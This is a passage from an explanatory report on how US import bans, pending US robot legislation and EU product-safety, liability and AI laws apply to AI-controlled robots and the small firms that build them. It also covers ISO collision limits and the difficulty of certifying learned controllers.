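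The order does not list robot components separately, so a builder can still import a motor or a battery. Its definition of a robot includes model weights, whether they run on board or on a server, but Sidley notes that the ban depends only on the origin of the hardware. The ban therefore covers a Chinese humanoid running an American model but not an American-made humanoid running a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The software's origin matters only if the maker applies for a Conditional Approval, because the application includes a question about it.

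A robot does not count as "foreign-produced" if it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. A robot built in the United States with $3,500 of American parts and $1,500 of foreign motors has an American share of 70%, so it passes now but would fail in 2029.

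The component test may have a large exception. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* states that the rule waives the test for products that anyone can buy off the shelf. If the FCC applies this waiver to robots, an American firm could assemble a humanoid mostly from Chinese parts and sell it legally. Sidley, by contrast, treats the cost calculation as the main new burden on companies, so a small firm would be wise to ask the FCC before relying on the waiver.

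### Who can still build in the United States

A hobbyist with an SO-101 on a desk can carry on as before, because the arm stays in one place. Teams that work with humanoids face more difficulty. They can buy models that are already authorised, but a maker cannot change the hardware of those models without a waiver. The FCC (2026) has waived its limits on some software updates until at least 1 January 2029, mainly those that fix security flaws or keep the robot working. It is less clear whether the waiver covers a new robot foundation model that gives the machine new skills.

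In October, the FCC granted its first waiver for hardware changes to an authorised robot, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* names the recipient as Intel, which uses foreign-made robots in its factories. University laboratories may find waivers harder to get because they have fewer lawyers than Intel. Laboratories can import some unauthorised robots for research, but the FCC has proposed cutting the limit from 4,000 units to 40.

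A startup that wants a Conditional Approval must apply by 1 January 2028. It must disclose its owners, list every component, and commit money to manufacturing in the United States. Morrison Foerster considers approval very unlikely for a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers.

Some American robot makers will gain. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* welcomes "a protected commercial market" in which they can compete. But their customers may pay more. ABC News reports that Nvidia's reference design for a humanoid uses a body from Unitree. Any team that starts from that design with a free Nvidia model depends on a Chinese machine.

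The ban is also an imprecise response to the danger that officials cite. They pointed to a flaw that exposed camera images and floor plans from thousands of household robots. Such a flaw is in the software, so a robot built in Ohio could have the same one. Meanwhile, the foreign robot models that Americans already own remain on sale.

### The GUARD Act and military robots

The FCC's ban does not affect federal government purchases, for which Congress has been working on separate rules. On 22 July the House passed its annual defence bill by 216 votes to 212, as Stassis (2026) reports in *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*. Section 163 of the bill would forbid the Pentagon to buy, lease or operate humanoids linked to foreign adversaries such as China, Russia and Iran, Chen writes in the South China Morning Post. *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect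 Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would apply a similar rule to ground robots throughout the federal government.

The GUARD Act (H.R. 9129) is aimed at the civilian market. It would put certain humanoid and four-legged robots on the Covered List, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports*. The bill had a subcommittee hearing on the day of the House vote, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Legislative Hearing Spotlights Moolenaar's Bill Banning Dangerous Robots* (2026). The House also put one part of it into the defence bill, according to the committee's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026). That part would make the Pentagon start the process of deciding whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide.

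None of this is law. In early December Congress was still debating the contents of the defence bill, and the GUARD Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. The FCC's ban, which came six days after the House vote, achieves much of the same goal and is broader because it also covers robots made in Germany or Japan. But a later administration could withdraw the finding behind the ban without an act of Congress, which repealing a statute would require.

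### Four European laws

The European Union does not exclude robots based on their origin. It makes the company that sells a machine responsible for its safety, mainly through four laws.

| Law | When it applies | What it requires of a robot maker |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | From 20 January 2027 | Assess the risks, meet safety requirements, keep a technical file and apply the CE mark |
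| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | To products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensate people injured by a defective product |
| Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting and supply security updates |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | From 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Manage risks, document the training data, keep logs and allow human oversight |

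The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, changed the date for the AI Act's duties on AI in regulated products, which were originally due in August 2027. It also set a new date of 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as screening job applicants, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The amendment also appears to leave AI in machines mainly to the Machinery Regulation, to which the European Commission can add requirements. If so, most robot makers will never face the AI Act's high-risk duties directly. Even under the original text, those duties applied to a machine's AI only if a separate law required an outside body to check it.

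### A small firm and an injured worker

Suppose five engineers in Lyon download a free model and fine-tune it to load trays into an oven. They install it in an arm bought from a large manufacturer and start selling the product to bakeries under their own name in March 2027. In June the arm swings a tray into a baker and breaks her wrist.

The firm is the manufacturer. Arm makers usually sell an arm as "partly completed machinery", because it has no specific use until somebody adds a gripper and a task. The company that completes the machine takes on the full legal duties. Buying an arm that already has a CE mark as a complete machine would probably not change this. A new controller that creates hazards the arm's maker did not plan for is a substantial modification, and whoever makes such a modification becomes the manufacturer.

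Before the first sale, the firm needed a written risk assessment covering foreseeable mistakes by users, such as a baker reaching in to catch a falling roll. It also needed drawings, test results, instructions and a signed declaration that the machine met the requirements. It has to keep these documents for ten years. The regulation also requires the machine to log some information, including which versions of the safety software the firm has installed.

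The firm could normally carry out the assessment itself. It would need an outside body if the robot used machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function, such as stopping when a person comes close. Whether that phrase covers a network whose weights are fixed after training is debatable. The firm can avoid the question by using the model only to choose movements and a conventional scanner and controller to stop the arm.

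The baker has to prove that the product was defective, that she was hurt, and that the defect caused the injury, but she does not have to show that the engineers were careless. A court can order the firm to disclose its evidence. If the firm refuses, or if it ignored a safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that the product was defective. A missing risk assessment could therefore decide the case. The firm cannot exclude this liability in a contract, and the directive sets no upper limit on compensation.

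The firm could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That argument would be difficult to make, because published tests already show that these models fail when objects lie outside the area covered in training.

### Whether the model's publisher is liable

The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so the developer of a faulty software component can be liable along with the maker of the machine. But the directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". If a manufacturer builds such software into a product, an injured person can claim from the manufacturer but not from the software's developer.

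This exclusion probably protects Ai2, a non-profit that does not charge for MolmoAct 2. It is less certain to protect Nvidia and Runway, because supplying a product free of charge can still be a commercial activity under the directive. The Cyber Resilience Act, which makes a similar distinction, gives the example of a developer who offers a free platform in order to earn money from other services. A lawyer for the baker could argue that Nvidia publishes GR00T to sell chips and that Runway publishes Praxis-1 to find customers.

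The directive's preamble describes free and open-source software as software that users can freely access, use, modify and redistribute. The Gemma terms, which come with π0.5, forbid some uses, so π0.5 might not qualify, whatever its publisher's motives.

Even a publisher outside the exclusion would have a good defence. The baker would have to show that the model was defective when the firm downloaded it. The firm then changed the weights, chose the gripper and decided how close people could stand. A component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The baker would have a better chance against the publisher if the fault was in the original weights, for example a hidden reaction to a certain image.

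The firm may have no one to claim against. Licences such as Apache 2.0 give no warranty and disclaim the publisher's liability. The disclaimer does not bind the baker, who never accepted the licence, but it will often prevent the firm from recovering its losses from the publisher. A company that pays for a hosted model can at least try to negotiate a better contract.

The Cyber Resilience Act gives the firm similar responsibility for security. From December 2027 the firm must check the free components it uses, list its software, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. In April 2026 researchers found a security flaw in LeRobot. If an intruder had used a flaw like that to move the arm, the firm would still have been liable to the baker.

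### Standards for arms and humanoids

The laws set goals, such as protecting people from moving parts, and technical standards describe how to meet them. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Its first part is for companies that make robot arms, and its second is for companies, like the firm in Lyon, that turn an arm into a working installation.

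For arms that share a space with people, the standard draws on ISO/TS 15066, which limits how hard a robot may hit each part of the body. A simple version of its calculation gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, m₁ is that part's effective mass and m₂ is the robot's. For a brief blow to the chest, F is 280 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and m₁ is 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 10.5 kg, it may move at up to 0.61 metres per second. The limit is about 1.36 metres per second for a hand, which is lighter and gets pushed aside.

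None of these numbers depends on the AI model, so a conventional controller can enforce the limit. Separate pressure limits cover hard edges, because a knife can injure someone at a much lower force.

Humanoids fit this approach badly. An industrial arm becomes safe when a controller cuts its power, but a humanoid without power falls over. Its balance controller, often a trained network, therefore does part of a safety system's job. ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. Until such a standard is available, a humanoid's maker has to argue from general principles that the robot is safe, and most buyers will keep it away from people.

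### Why a learned controller is hard to certify

Robot safety functions often have to reach "performance level d", which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. An engineer can calculate the failure rate of an emergency stop because manufacturers know how often their relays fail. With two relays in series, the stop still works if one sticks.

A learned controller has no such failure rate because its errors depend on what the camera sees. The same network always gives similar outputs for similar images, so it might work for a year and then fail every time the baker wears white gloves.

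Testing cannot easily fill the gap. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, one robot would have to run day and night for 342 years (3 million hours) without such a failure. A hundred robots would need more than three years, and the test conditions would have to match those in every bakery.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) gives guidance on AI in safety functions, but as a technical report it sets no requirements that an inspector could certify against. In practice, companies certify the conventional safety system and treat the model as a component that might produce any output at any time. This works well for a robot arm guarded by a safety scanner. It offers much less protection when the task itself is dangerous, as when a robot helps a patient out of bed, because the patient's safety then depends on the robot's ordinary movements, which the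 model controls.

### Mandatory testing

Perlo and colleagues propose mandatory testing and certification for AI-controlled machines, and clearer liability rules. Mandatory testing and certification would go further than the Machinery Regulation, which lets most makers assess their own machines. An outside tester could catch faults that a small firm misses or avoids looking for.

Testing would have to apply to the finished robot, since the same weights can be harmless in a hobby arm and dangerous in an industrial one. That would also leave publishers free to release their models. But regulators would have to decide which updates require a new test. Requiring one after every round of fine-tuning would give makers a reason to leave known faults uncorrected, but if no update required one, the robot would soon be running a different controller from the one certified.

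A sensible testing requirement would depend on how much harm the robot can do. Speed and force limits could be enough for weak, slow arms, without a test of the model. Mandatory tests would be most useful for strong mobile robots that work near the public, because no simple limit makes all of their errors harmless.

### Whether compliance cancels the saving

At $2 per GPU-hour, training Llama 2's smallest version and then OpenVLA would cost roughly $410,000 in computing. Paying people $30 an hour to record the 10,000 hours of robot data behind π0 would cost at least another $300,000. A firm that starts from free weights avoids most of these costs.

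Even if the risk assessment, tests, consultant and paperwork cost the firm in Lyon $80,000, the free model would still leave it far better off. A firm that trained its own model would also have to pay for compliance, so the rules do not favour closed models over open ones in general.

Compliance is a fixed cost, so it is hardest on small sellers. A compliance cost of $80,000 adds $80 to each arm if a company sells 1,000 of them, but $4,000 if it sells 20, which is more than many small robot arms cost. Insurance is an additional expense, and a single serious injury could bankrupt a firm of five people.

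The choice of free model also affects the paperwork. A firm that chooses π0.5 over the fully open MolmoAct 2 cannot check the training data, so it may need extra tests, which could cost more than any difference in performance is worth.

People who don't sell robots avoid most of these costs. The Machinery Regulation exempts machines designed specifically for temporary research use in a laboratory, and a student who builds a robot at a hackathon has not put a product on the market. The rules therefore do little to stop people from entering robotics as researchers or hobbyists. They do add a lot of work between a working prototype and a first sale, and a free model does not reduce it.
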